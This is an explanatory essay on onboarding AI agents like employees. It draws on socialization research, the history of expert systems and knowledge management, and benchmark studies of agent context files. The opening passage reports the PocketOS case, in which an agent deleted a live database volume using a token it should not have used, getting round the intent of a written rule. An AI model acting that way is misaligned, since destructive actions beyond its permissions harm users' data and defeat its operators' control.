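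PocketOS had also given the agent written rules. The rule the agent later quoted forbade destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally forbid it, but any programmer would understand that the reason for the rule also applies to the database. A note about where the live data was stored might have saved the volume, but it would not have stopped the agent from using a token it should not have used.

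## Should an agent be onboarded like an employee?

PocketOS relied partly on written rules to control its agent. Few employers would give a new employee only a list of rules. Some management writers now advise companies to onboard agents much as they onboard people. Whether this is good advice depends on what onboarding does for people.

### Six choices in taking people in

Van Maanen and Schein (1977), in *Toward a theory of organizational socialization*, a working paper that became a book chapter in 1979, described six choices that an organization makes when it takes people in:

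- It can train newcomers as a group or one at a time (collective or individual).
- It can keep them away from the real work while they learn, or put them straight into it (formal or informal).
- It can take them through a set order of steps or leave the order to chance (sequential or random).
- It can tell them how long the process will last or leave that open (fixed or variable).
- It can give them an experienced insider to learn from, or nobody who has done the job before (serial or disjunctive).
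- It can affirm the identity they arrive with or try to replace it (investiture or divestiture).

In 1986 Gareth Jones turned these choices into a questionnaire and placed them on a single scale. At one end, institutionalized onboarding combines the first option in each pair, so it is structured and common to all newcomers. At the other, individualized onboarding combines the second options and leaves most of the learning to the newcomer and her team. Jones found that newcomers given structured onboarding tend to keep a role as they found it, while those left to themselves are more likely to change it.

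In *Socialization tactics* (1996), Ashforth and Saks found a similar pattern among business school graduates surveyed four and ten months into new jobs. Graduates with more structured onboarding reported less stress, more satisfaction and fewer attempts to change their role. But those who rated their own performance highest tended to have had individualized onboarding.

Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) point out in *Breaking Them in or Eliciting Their Best?* that Van Maanen and Schein saw individualized onboarding as a way to build on what a particular person brings. On Jones's scale, individualized onboarding instead describes newcomers whom nobody trains or mentors. One statement in his questionnaire, which QIC-WD quotes, is about learning much of the job by trial and error. Studies that use the scale therefore mostly compare structure with neglect, and provide little evidence about careful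 onboarding designed for one person.

### What goes with good adjustment

Bauer and colleagues reviewed 256 studies and could combine the results of 183. They examined the three standard measures of adjustment and perceived fit, a newcomer's sense of being suited to the job and the organization. The table gives their average correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

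| Part of onboarding | Role clarity | Task mastery | Social acceptance | Perceived fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured tactics overall | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Social tactics (role models, affirmed identity) | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Content tactics (set order, set timetable) | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Context tactics (group, separate training) | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
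| Mentoring and support from insiders | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Undermining by insiders | −0.39 | −0.50 | −0.42 | no studies |
| Information seeking by the newcomer | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Structure is associated with better adjustment on every measure, but it explains only part of the differences between people, since a correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16 percent of the variation in role clarity. Of the three groups of tactics, social tactics have the strongest links with adjustment. Training newcomers together and away from the job, which many people would call onboarding, has the weakest link with being able to do the job. Undermining by insiders is more strongly linked to task mastery and social acceptance than any of the tactics are, though not to role clarity. Each figure for undermining comes from only two to five samples.

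An earlier meta-analysis by Bauer's group, *Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (2007), covered 70 samples and considered only tactics and information seeking as influences on adjustment. Information seeking had weaker correlations in that study (0.14 to 0.17) but seemed more important, because the combined model linked it to both role clarity and social acceptance. The new model also includes mentoring and proactive personality, a tendency to take the initiative, and it links information seeking only to social acceptance, and weakly (0.11). One possible reason is that people who take the initiative or have a helpful mentor also ask more questions, so the earlier model would have attributed some of the effect of proactive personality or mentoring to information seeking.

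These figures don't show that onboarding causes good adjustment. Only 40 percent of the studies used information from anyone besides the newcomers, and people who are happy in their jobs may remember their first weeks more favorably. Managers may also give more help to newcomers who are already doing well.

### One hour at a call center

Cable and colleagues ran an experiment at Wipro BPO, an Indian company that provides phone and online customer support for other firms. They followed 605 recruits, who joined in batches of 15 to 25. A control group of 408 went through the company's usual onboarding, which focused on skills. Two other groups had the same training plus one extra hour on their first day.

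In the extra hour, 101 recruits heard a senior leader and a star performer explain why Wipro was an outstanding organization, then wrote down what made them proud to join it. Each received two sweatshirts with the company's name. The other 96 spent the hour on themselves. They worked alone on a puzzle about surviving at sea, wrote about what made them unique and when they had been at their best, and used what they had written to introduce themselves to their group. Their sweatshirts had their own names on them.

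More than half of all recruits left within about seven months. Compared with recruits who had talked about themselves, turnover was 47.2 percent higher in the control group and 26.7 percent higher in the group that had heard about the company. Customer ratings were available for only 97 recruits, all working for the same client. Among them, those who had talked about themselves scored about 10 percentage points higher than the control group, but not significantly higher than those who had heard about the company.

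The experiment is smaller than it looks because Cable and colleagues assigned whole batches, rather than individual recruits, to each group. The 197 recruits who had an extra hour probably came from only about ten batches, and one good trainer could have affected a whole batch. The groups were also spread unevenly across clients, but the difference in turnover remained when the researchers looked only at the two clients that had recruits from all three groups.

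Researchers have accused Francesca Gino, a co-author of the paper, of manipulating data in other papers, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors (2023), a website where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint work, Cable and Staats state that she was not involved in collecting the Wipro data. Cable writes that they have the data and have reproduced the results, but cannot publish the data because of an agreement with the company. A laboratory study in the same paper found a similar effect, but it adds little support because Gino led the data collection and her co-authors do not have the data.

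If the Wipro result holds, it is hard to apply to agents. All three groups received the same job training. The extra hour changed how the company welcomed its recruits, which affected whether they stayed. An agent does not decide to stay or leave, and it has no earlier working life for a company to recognize.

### The six tactics applied to an agent

The hospital's purchasing agent can still benefit from some of what onboarding does, though each tactic needs a separate look.

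A set sequence has a clear counterpart for an agent within a single session. The hospital can write a procedure that tells the agent to check the supplier list, then the spending limit, then the stock, and software can load the instructions for each step when the agent reaches it. Giving the agent easy orders in its first week and hard ones in its second teaches it nothing, but shows the buyers what it can handle.

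A fixed timetable helps people because they know when they will be trusted with the full job. The hospital could also plan to widen the agent's permissions after a month, but the agent won't improve just because a month has passed, so the decision should depend on test results. Fixed dates are more useful for reviewing an agent than for promoting it. i4cp's *Onboard an AI Agent Like an Intern*, advice for human resources departments, recommends quarterly reviews because an agent that works well at launch may later drift.

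For an agent, the equivalent of formal training away from the real work is a test environment with invented orders and no connection to suppliers. Unlike a recruit, who keeps the skills she practiced in training, the agent keeps nothing from the test, so its mistakes are useful only if somebody uses them to change its instructions, tools or permissions.

Worked examples are a partial counterpart to serial onboarding. An experienced buyer can choose ten past orders and explain in two sentences why she handled each one as she did. The agent can then read these explanations whenever it faces a similar order. This covers some of what a role model provides, but the buyer has to know in advance which orders will be instructive. A recruit sitting next to her would see the odd cases as they came up and could ask about them.

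Collective onboarding has no real counterpart for agents. Trainees who start together compare notes, cover for one another and later have friends in other departments. The hospital can run fifty copies of the agent with identical files, and they will start out more alike than any group of trainees, but they will have none of these ties. For an agent, the useful part of this tactic is the common content.

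Investiture, which affirms what a newcomer brings to the job, has no counterpart either. An instruction such as "you are an experienced hospital buyer" may change how an agent writes, but it only assigns a role. Social tactics, the strongest group in the meta-analysis, combine role models with investiture, so an agent can receive at most part of what role models provide. Content tactics transfer best, and in people they are most closely associated with role clarity.

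### One setup for everyone, or one for each team?

After deciding what to tell an agent, an organization has to decide whether to tell every agent the same thing. Suppose the hospital's twelve departments all use the purchasing agent, and the shared context file has a rule to confirm every phone order by email. The rule alarms the surgical wards.

With a single standard setup, an auditor will find the same record for every order, and a buyer who moves to another department will know how the agent behaves there. But the setup fits the surgical wards badly, and their staff will keep phoning the office to ask what the problem is.

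The surgical team could have its own file, which tells the agent not to send confirmations. This would suit the wards but create conflicts elsewhere. Suppose a surgical nurse phones in an order for supplies that the pharmacy will store. The pharmacy's file requires a confirmation email, but the surgical file forbids one. An experienced buyer would email the pharmacy and not the ward. An agent given both files might follow either rule, and might choose differently next time.

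Separate files also take more upkeep. If the finance office decides that every confirmation must include an order number, a standard setup needs one edit, while separate setups for each department need up to twelve. If each department independently has a 90 percent chance of making the change correctly, the chance that all twelve do is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent.

Setting up an agent separately for each user takes this further. A buyer might tell her agent to skip confirmations for colleagues she trusts, which would suit her well. But while she was on vacation, her replacement's agent would start sending them again, and nobody else would know why.

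The hospital could keep one shared file and add a few local exceptions, each with a reason and its maintainer's name. Hospital-wide rules on spending and confidentiality would override any exception. An exception worded as "The surgical team's agent sends no confirmations" causes the conflict over the pharmacy order. Wording it as "Do not email confirmations to the surgical wards, because they read them as a sign of trouble" avoids the conflict, since the agent can still email the pharmacy.

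Keeping these files in one shared place also makes them easier to check and reuse than what a recruit learns, which stays mostly in her head. tianpan.co's *Onboarding an Agent Like a Junior Engineer Is a Category Error*, a blog post for engineering managers, points out that colleagues can review such files, track changes to them and use them with every agent at once.

Some limits should hold whatever instructions an agent has read. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, recommend that each agent have its own digital identity, restricted permissions and fixed controls. For example, the hospital's purchasing system could reject any order above the spending limit.

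### Is an agent like an intern?

The best-known case for onboarding agents like people is Fuller's (2026) *Harvard Business Review* article, *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*. He advises companies to write a job description for each agent that lists its responsibilities and decision rights, assign it a human supervisor and measure its performance. He also argues that an agent should start like an intern and prove itself before full deployment.

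Fuller is concerned more with the company than with the agent. He argues that companies miss out on AI's value because they have not reorganized work around it. Writing a job description forces managers to decide which tasks belong to people and which to machines, and it helps colleagues understand what the agent contributes. This is a good argument, and it does not depend on agents resembling people. A job description that confined PocketOS's agent to the test system might have prompted somebody to ask whether its access was limited in the same way.

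Some companies already onboard agents like employees. Every's *What I Learned Onboarding Our AI Project Manager* (2026) describes a consulting team with two agents in a trial period. The team had already brought in an agent called Claudie, which by its own account saves 15 hours a week, and found it harder to onboard than a human hire, though this is only one team's impression.

The tianpan.co blog post on junior engineers argues the opposite. Because an agent does not carry lessons from one session to the next, three habits of good management become mistakes: waiting for the agent to grow into the job, being patient when it repeats an error, and spending an hour explaining something in a chat that will end. If an agent makes the same error twice, the post recommends changing the files, tests or tools so that the error cannot happen again.

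This view is right about where the effort should go, but it goes too far in saying that ten clean tasks reveal almost nothing about the eleventh. An agent with a 20 percent chance of a serious error on each task would complete ten tasks without such an error only about 11 percent of the time, assuming similar tasks and independent errors. A clean record therefore makes a high error rate unlikely. But an agent with a 5 percent chance of error would produce the same record about 60 percent of the time, so the record cannot show that the agent is safe enough to order surgical supplies unsupervised. It also doesn't show whether the agent is improving, and it becomes much less informative when the developer replaces the model.

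Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, takes a position between the two, calling groups of agents a "partial organizational analogue". These groups divide work and coordinate as human teams do, but their behavior rests on prompts, memory, tools and permissions, while human teams also depend on trust, identity and socialization. Liu simulated 8,000 tasks under seven ways of organizing agents and also ran real models. Arrangements that imitated human teams often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, while arrangements with a shared record did better. The simulation was built to explore Liu's own theory, and it concerned agents working with one another rather than joining a company. Still, the results give a reason to test an arrangement that suits people before using it for agents.

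The two sides largely agree on the practical steps: clear instructions, small first tasks and human review. Their disagreement matters most when the trial period ends. A supervisor checks an intern closely at first and then steps back, because the intern learns and will have to answer for her mistakes. An agent does not learn or answer for its mistakes by itself. A good record might justify checking fewer of its routine orders, which the hospital can cancel or return, but the hospital should expect to keep checking the rest.

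Responsibility also has to stay with a person. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that employees who work with agents are becoming responsible for directing and overseeing them, and that most companies do not train them for this. Fuller recommends giving agents names to clarify their roles. A name helps colleagues know which agent handles what, but it may also lead them to assume the agent remembers last week's conversation, as a colleague would. If the hospital names its purchasing agent, it should also tell the staff which buyer is responsible for the agent's orders and adds their corrections to the agent's file.

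## Why did earlier attempts to write down know-how fall short?

The buyer who adds corrections to the purchasing agent's file is doing a little knowledge engineering, a term computer scientists began using in the late 1960s. Knowledge engineers asked experts how they reached their decisions and turned the answers into rules for a computer program. In the 1990s many companies tried something similar for human readers, filling databases with employees' notes and advice. Some of these systems worked well, but many held far less of what people knew than their builders had hoped.

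### A program made of rules

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge to problems in a narrow field. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) describes one called PUFF, which Feigenbaum's group at Stanford University built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco to interpret breathing tests. A patient breathed through a tube, an instrument measured the air, and PUFF printed a diagnosis for the patient's doctor.

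All of PUFF's medical knowledge was in 55 if-then rules. In plain words, rule 31 is:

- IF the patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed,
- AND gas passes from the lungs into the blood at least mildly less well than it should,
- AND the lungs hold at least 110 percent of the predicted volume of air,
- AND the share of that air left after breathing out fully is at least 10 points above the predicted share,
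- THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that the patient has emphysema.

Feigenbaum describes a patient who had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 48 years and came with a diagnosis of bronchitis. The patient's lungs held 127 percent of the predicted volume, the share of air left after exhaling was 21 points too high, and gas transfer was 48 percent of normal. These results met every condition, so PUFF reported signs of emphysema as well as bronchitis.

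PUFF reasoned backward from possible diagnoses, so to find out whether rule 31 applied, it first used other rules to determine how obstructed the airways were. Two measurements pointed to "moderately severe" with a certainty of 0.7 each, and another pointed to "severe" with 0.9. PUFF combined the two 0.7s as 0.7 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.91, because the second measurement removes 70 percent of the doubt that the first one left. It therefore chose "moderately severe" over "severe", by 0.91 to 0.90. These certainties represent an expert's confidence, and nobody had calculated them from patient records.

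The software that chained the rules together came from MYCIN, an earlier Stanford program for diagnosing infections. The engineers replaced its rules about infections with rules about lungs. Feigenbaum concluded from such projects that a program's performance depends mainly on its specialist knowledge and much less on its method of reasoning. Getting that knowledge was the hard part of building such a program.

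### Interviewing the expert

The rules in PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, came from one lung physiologist at the medical center and were not in any medical textbook. The engineers chose 100 past cases that covered the range of lung diseases and went through them with the physiologist. They turned each piece of knowledge into a rule, added it to the program and ran more cases. Some diagnoses followed logically from the rules but were wrong, which sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the physiologist. Each mistake exposed a gap or a contradiction, which the engineers and the physiologist then repaired.

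Building PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 20 weeks of work by the engineers. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert about 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly Feigenbaum's group counted differences in severity. This shows that PUFF had captured the expert's judgment, but not that the expert was right.

Feigenbaum thought that much of experts' knowledge stays private because they cannot explain it. He wrote that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", which is close to Polanyi's view. But he was more hopeful than Polanyi, because he believed that a second person could uncover this knowledge by patiently working through many specific problems with the expert. PUFF is evidence for this, at least for a task that goes from a few measurements to a short list of diagnoses. In Collins's terms, much of what the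 physiologist knew was relational tacit knowledge, and nobody had asked about it in enough detail before.

Asking in that much detail is slow. If every 55 rules took 20 weeks, a system of 6,200 rules would take one engineer about 45 years. Feigenbaum later called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

Engineers also missed knowledge that experts could have given them. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed knowledge engineers in American laboratories from the mid-1980s and described them in *Engineering Knowledge* (1993). They tended to treat knowledge as something in one person's head, so they interviewed a single expert and rarely watched anyone work, though what people say about their work can differ from what they do. The engineers filled the gaps with their own common sense, often without noticing, and left out most of the social side of the job.

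At the hospital, an engineer of this kind would interview the head of purchasing and learn the spending limits and the list of approved suppliers. He would probably not hear about the chief surgeon's influence over the glove contract, because neither he nor the head of purchasing would think of it as purchasing knowledge.

### Cases that no rule foresaw

Rules also fail in cases their authors did not anticipate. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who criticized expert systems for this, gave the example of a program that approves car loans. It might accept a teenager who claims to have held the same job for 20 years, because no rule says that people cannot work before they are born. The loan officer who supplied the rules knows this and could easily say it, but would never think to mention it.

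In 1984 Lenat began a project called Cyc to write down this common sense by hand. His staff entered everyday facts, such as that people cannot be in two places at once, in a formal language that a program could reason with. They sorted the facts into contexts, so something true in a vampire novel would not count as true in a hospital. Cyc grew to millions of entries over the following decades and found some commercial uses, but it never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had planned.

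Language models have since learned much of this common sense from ordinary text, without anyone listing it. They can also sometimes handle a case that a local rule does not cover. Suppose a supplier recalls a batch of gloves that the surgical wards have already ordered. The agent's file has a rule against sending the wards confirmation emails because these alarm them, but an experienced buyer would contact the wards immediately. The agent might do so too, since the file gives the reason for the rule and alarm is now appropriate, whereas an expert system would have needed another rule.

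By the mid-1980s, businesses were investing heavily in expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) compared the unrealistic expectations of the time with the results of actual projects, and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. Narrow applications have lasted best. At a meeting of expert systems pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), Reid Smith described recent work as specific solutions to specific problems, such as scheduling at Ford or detecting securities fraud.

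### Half the rules change every year

XCON, the best-known commercial expert system, avoided the problem of unforeseen cases fairly well because its subject was narrow. The computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used it to check customers' orders and work out how the parts fit together. A typical computer had about 90 components, including cabinets, devices and cables, and many rules governed which ones could be combined.

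*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 changes every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so Digital created a new programming language, RIME, and began rewriting the system in it.

A set of rules gets harder to maintain as it grows because the rules affect one another. One rule may set a value that decides whether another applies, so a programmer who edits the first can break the second without touching it. A set of 55 rules has 1,485 pairs that could interact this way, and a set of 6,200 has about 19 million. In most of these pairs the rules don't affect each other, but the programmer has to know in which pairs they do.

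Even if interviews had captured everything Digital's engineers knew, and no order had ever fallen outside the program's rules, the company would still have had to revise those rules as new products made old ones wrong. The hospital's files can become outdated in the same way whenever it changes a supplier or a contract.

### Turning one person's skill into another's

Knowledge management, the effort to collect and share what employees know, became popular in companies in the 1990s. Its best-known theory came from Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi in 1995. Sundaresan (2026), in *Hivemind*, uses it to design a way for AI agents to share employees' knowledge. The theory has four steps:

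- Socialization passes tacit knowledge from one person to another through shared work. This is a narrower meaning than organizational socialization.
- Externalization puts tacit knowledge into words or diagrams.
- Combination merges documents into new ones.
- Internalization turns what people read back into skill, through practice.

Nonaka's standard example is a bread machine that the Japanese company Matsushita developed in the 1980s. Early versions made poor bread. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, trained with a hotel baker in Osaka and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. She described the movement to the engineers, who added ribs inside the machine to imitate it.

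The organization theorist Haridimos Tsoukas objected to this account in *Do We Really Understand Tacit Knowledge?*, published in 2003. He argued that people can only show tacit knowledge in what they do, and that it is not a stock of statements that someone could write down. A person hammering a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feeling in her hand without focusing on it. A description of that feeling is useful, but it does not convert her skill into words.

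The two views differ on what a file can convey. Nonaka and Takeuchi's view fits the Friday cut-off for glove orders well. Tsoukas is more convincing about the judgment of which "urgent" orders can wait, since a new colleague could read a helpful page about it and still make mistakes for months. Sundaresan accepts a similar limit. He writes that the traces employees leave while working with an AI assistant are only residues of tacit knowledge, and that only the relational kind of Collins's three is within reach.

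### Databases that few people filled

In *Learning from Notes* (1992), Wanda Orlikowski studied a large consulting firm as it introduced Lotus Notes, an early program for sharing documents and discussions. The firm's managers expected consultants to pool their expertise. But consultants competed for promotion, those who did not advance were pushed out, and much of a consultant's value lay in knowing things that others did not. They also had to account for their hours to clients, and no client would pay for time spent learning the software. Many treated Notes as a faster way to do their own work. Their reasons for not sharing had little to do with the software, though Orlikowski observed only the first months and habits may have changed later.

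Sundaresan's survey of later research adds more ordinary obstacles. Employees often do not know who would benefit from what they know, nothing prompts them to share it, and they are too busy to explain. Some hide knowledge on purpose, which studies link to competition, a feeling of owning the knowledge, and hostile treatment at work.

Bakal cites Gabriel Szulanski's research on how companies move good practices from one unit to another for the finding that motivation was not the main barrier. People often did not understand why a practice worked, the receiving unit lacked the background to use it, or the two sides got on badly. This finding conflicts with Orlikowski's, possibly because Szulanski studied transfers that companies had already started, so people who never offered their know-how would not appear in his data.

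Filling a database is not enough either. In *When Using Knowledge Can Hurt Performance* (2005), Martine Haas and Morten Hansen studied 182 sales teams at a management consulting company that were bidding for contracts. Among experienced teams, those that used more of the firm's electronic documents were less likely to win. Haas and Hansen argue that these teams had little to learn from the documents and lost time they could have spent fitting the bid to the client. Teams that were already struggling may also have searched more, which would produce the same pattern. In either case, the number of documents people open is a poor measure of whether a repository helps them.

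Lynne Markus's *Toward a Theory of Knowledge Reuse* (2001) describes how much explanation different readers need to use a record. People who reread their own team's records need very little, since they remember the background. People who do the same job elsewhere need more. Novices need the terms and assumptions explained, and analysts who search old records for a new purpose need to know how and why somebody made them. Adding this explanation takes the writer time and mostly benefits strangers, so writers tend to skip it.

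An AI purchasing agent that reads old order notes faces the same problem as Markus's analysts. The buyers wrote "as agreed with Ward 6" for themselves, so they had no reason to record what was agreed.

### Why Xerox's Eureka worked

Xerox had more success with Eureka, a database of repair tips for the technicians who serviced its copiers. Daniel Bobrow, who had co-written the 1986 warning about expert systems, was one of the researchers behind it and wrote about it with Jack Whalen in 2002. The researchers had first built an expert system that diagnosed faults. Technicians were impressed but said their real trouble was with faults the documentation did not cover, many of which they already solved by swapping stories.

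Eureka gave those stories a wider audience. A technician who found a new fix wrote a short tip, and experienced technicians checked it before it went out to everyone. Each tip carried its author's name, and when managers proposed paying for tips, technicians preferred the credit. Xerox reported that Eureka saved it about 100 million dollars, though this is the company's own estimate.

Eureka differed from the consulting firm's database in several ways. Its writers and readers had the same training and worked on the same machines, so a tip could be short. A reader could try it on the next broken copier and see within minutes whether it worked. The checkers kept out bad advice, and a good tip raised the author's standing among colleagues whose opinion he valued. As far as the published accounts show, sharing a fix did not help a rival compete for the technician's job.

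The same design would suit some of what the hospital's buyers know. A tip for getting a rejected order through the purchasing system is short and easy to check. Advice on handling the finance director fits less well, because nobody can test it twice under the same conditions and nobody will put their name to it.

### What a language model changes

A language model removes several of the obstacles that held back both expert systems and company databases. PUFF's engineers had to turn everything the physiologist said into exact conditions. An agent can use a sentence like "the surgical wards get nervous when we email them", even in the middle of a long message about something else. It can also read thousands of old order notes in the time a buyer takes to read a few, which makes consulting a repository faster, though not necessarily a better idea.

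Language models also improve search. Sundaresan points out that departments invent their own names for the same thing, so a search for one name silently misses entries under another. His design uses a language model to match the names. If the surgical wards say "theater packs" and the supplier's catalog says "procedure kits", a model can probably connect them, while an older search program would have returned nothing.

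A model still cannot find a reason that nobody recorded, and it may make up a plausible one instead. Stale entries may also be more dangerous than they were in XCON, where an outdated rule would often produce a configuration that an engineer could see was wrong. An agent that reads an old note about a supplier will write a fluent, reasonable email to someone who left last year, and the email may not reveal the error. A model can edit a file faster than a programmer could change XCON's rules, but somebody still has to notice that the information is out of date.

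Models could also ease the knowledge acquisition bottleneck by doing the interviewing. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, published in 2025, Gianlucca Zuin and colleagues tested an agent that questions employees to reconstruct missing descriptions of a company's data. In 864 simulations of invented companies, it recovered about 95 percent of the information. This is encouraging evidence that agents can find the right people and ask them follow-up questions. But some simulated employee could already state each fact, so the simulations don't test the physiologist's problem of not knowing what he knows.

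A better test would copy the method of Feigenbaum's group. The model would interview a buyer about past orders, write down her rules, apply them to orders it had not seen, and show her the ones it got wrong. Researchers could count the hours of her time each improvement took and compare that with PUFF's 50 hours. A model would cost far less than 20 weeks of an engineer's time. But its interviews might have the flaw that Forsythe criticized, since a chat collects only what a person says about her work.

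Evidence from real companies is thinner. Bakal reports that Yahoo turned engineering knowledge into 87 skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads when a task requires them, often with a program that checks the result. In an anonymous survey of 67 engineers, the average estimate of time saved was 2.6 hours a week. However, Bakal works at Yahoo, and people can misjudge such savings. Developers in METR's 2025 study, for example, wrongly believed that AI had sped them up. The survey also doesn't show how much context files improve an agent's own work, which researchers have tested directly.

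Sundaresan's *Hivemind* tries to shift control of the knowledge from the employer to employees. Each employee's AI assistant keeps its own store of notes, and other assistants can query it only within limits the employee has set. Alice's assistant could query Bob's to find out how he solved a login problem three months ago, without interrupting him. Sundaresan hypothesizes that a central store discourages people from contributing because their employer can see everything they add, but the research he cites on monitoring is mixed. His prototype runs, but he has not measured whether it helps anybody.

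### When the employer asks for a worker's skills

Chinese technology workers have recently faced the question of motive more sharply than Orlikowski's consultants did. On March 30, 2026, Zhou Tianyi, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, released colleague.skill, a free tool he had built in about four hours. According to ECNS's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (2026), a user uploads a coworker's chat logs, reports and presentations, and the tool produces an agent that imitates how the coworker worked and communicated.

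Accounts of Zhou's purpose differ. ECNS reports that he wanted to preserve knowledge that is lost when people leave, while the South China Morning Post reports that he wanted to spare people repetitive work. Tangermann, in *Chinese Workers Horrified as Bosses Direct Them to Train Their AI Replacements*, relays an MIT Technology Review report that the project began as a joke about layoffs. ECNS also cites industry insiders who say some companies now require employees to submit skills, but none of these reports gives a reliable count of those companies.

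The results so far look modest. ECNS describes a gaming media company in Shandong province where staff can question an imitation of a former colleague, made with the colleague's consent. It answers routine questions, organizes spreadsheets and sends calendar invitations, but an employee there said it was not as smart as the real person. Another worker told MIT Technology Review that the tool was surprisingly good and even captured how a person reacts and uses punctuation. Punctuation is much easier to imitate than judgment, and a convincing style may lead colleagues to trust the answers more than they should.

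Employees who write the fullest reports give such a tool the most to work with, so the most conscientious become the easiest to replace. Deng Xiaoxian, an AI product manager, told ECNS that this was unfair. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes how workers responded. Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, a tool called anti-distillation.skill appeared. It removes the useful insights from a worker's documents while keeping them correct, and it saves the real version for the worker. Another tool, keep-a-hand.skill, helps people identify the judgment that is hardest to replace and withhold it while handing over standard procedures.

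This is knowledge hiding with better tools, and it would be difficult to detect. A manager who reads the rewritten document sees nothing false in it, and may blame the limits of AI when the agent that uses it behaves like a competent stranger. PUFF's engineers would have noticed the problem because they ran every new rule on real cases. A company could also test each submitted skill on past work, but it would need somebody who knows the right answers, and that may be the person who wrote the skill.

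Some employers buy know-how instead. Novaknown's *China's Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026) reports that platforms run by Alibaba and ByteDance pay teachers, engineers, architects and others 100 to 500 yuan per task to show how they work, for example by drafting legal advice or assessing a company's profits. The platforms keep broad rights to reuse the material. Payment gives people a reason to contribute, but these tasks collect general professional knowledge, and an outsider could not sell the hospital what its own purchasing staff know.

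Caixin Global reports a proposal for "data dividends", which would give workers a share of the value their skills produce after a company extracts them. It also reports that Chinese courts have begun to rule that upgrading to AI does not by itself justify changing a worker's job without consent. Workers who want to challenge the use of their data find it very hard to prove which records a company used to train a model.

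Eureka's technicians were content to have their names on their tips, but those tips went to colleagues, not to a possible substitute. If the hospital asks the purchasing officer to explain how she handles the surgical wards, she will probably care less about being credited in the file than about what the hospital plans to do with her job once the agent can handle those wards too.

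## How much do written context files help an agent?

Researchers have tested context files mostly on software projects, where developers write them in large numbers and automatic tests can check the agent's work. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 60,000 public projects with context files.

### What the files contain

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of context files from 268 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history). Each version contained about 24 instructions, most commonly about how to write the code, followed by testing and documentation.

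Some coding agents can use several context files for one project. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a version of Claude Code that read a context file in the project's main folder at the start of every session, and read files in subfolders only when its work involved those subfolders.

A skill is a folder with an instruction file and sometimes scripts, templates or worked examples. The agent first sees a short description of each skill and opens the full instructions if the description seems to fit the task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the instruction file of a typical public skill is about 1,200 tokens long.

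A context file is loaded in every session, so it takes up room in the context window even when nothing in it is relevant. A skill takes up little room until the agent opens it, but the agent may fail to open the one it needs.

Suppose a small software team maintains the hospital's purchasing system and gives its coding agent a six-line file.

| Line in the file | Could the agent have found this for itself? |
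|---|---|
| Orders are in the "orders" folder and suppliers are in the "suppliers" folder. | Yes, by listing the folders |
| Run the tests with the command "make test". | Yes, from the project's build file |
| Write clear, readable code. | It already knows this from training |
| The full test run takes 25 minutes. While working, test only the part you changed. | Only by starting a full run and waiting |
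| Do not rename the "ward_code" column. A spreadsheet in the finance office reads it. | No, because the spreadsheet is not in the repository |
| Do not release changes on Thursday mornings, when the buyers prepare the spending report. | No |

Real files contain many lines like the first three, and the best-known test of context files suggests that such lines do little good.

### The ETH Zurich test

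Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich and LogicStar.ai built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written context files. Four agents attempted each task with no context file, with the developers' file, and with a file that a model generated using the command recommended by the agent's maker. The agents also attempted the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with and without a generated file. Those tasks come from popular projects that have no context files of their own. An agent solved a task if its code passed all the automatic tests.

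The table gives the percentage of the 138 tasks that each agent solved.

| Agent and model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |

On average, the developers' files raised success by 2.4 percentage points, mostly because of the weakest model. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered success by about 2 points here and by half a point on SWE-bench Lite, and chance could easily explain both. The gap of about 4 points between the developers' and generated files is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.038). Bakal cites this study as finding that both kinds of file reduce success, but the study's figures for the developers'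 files don't support that.

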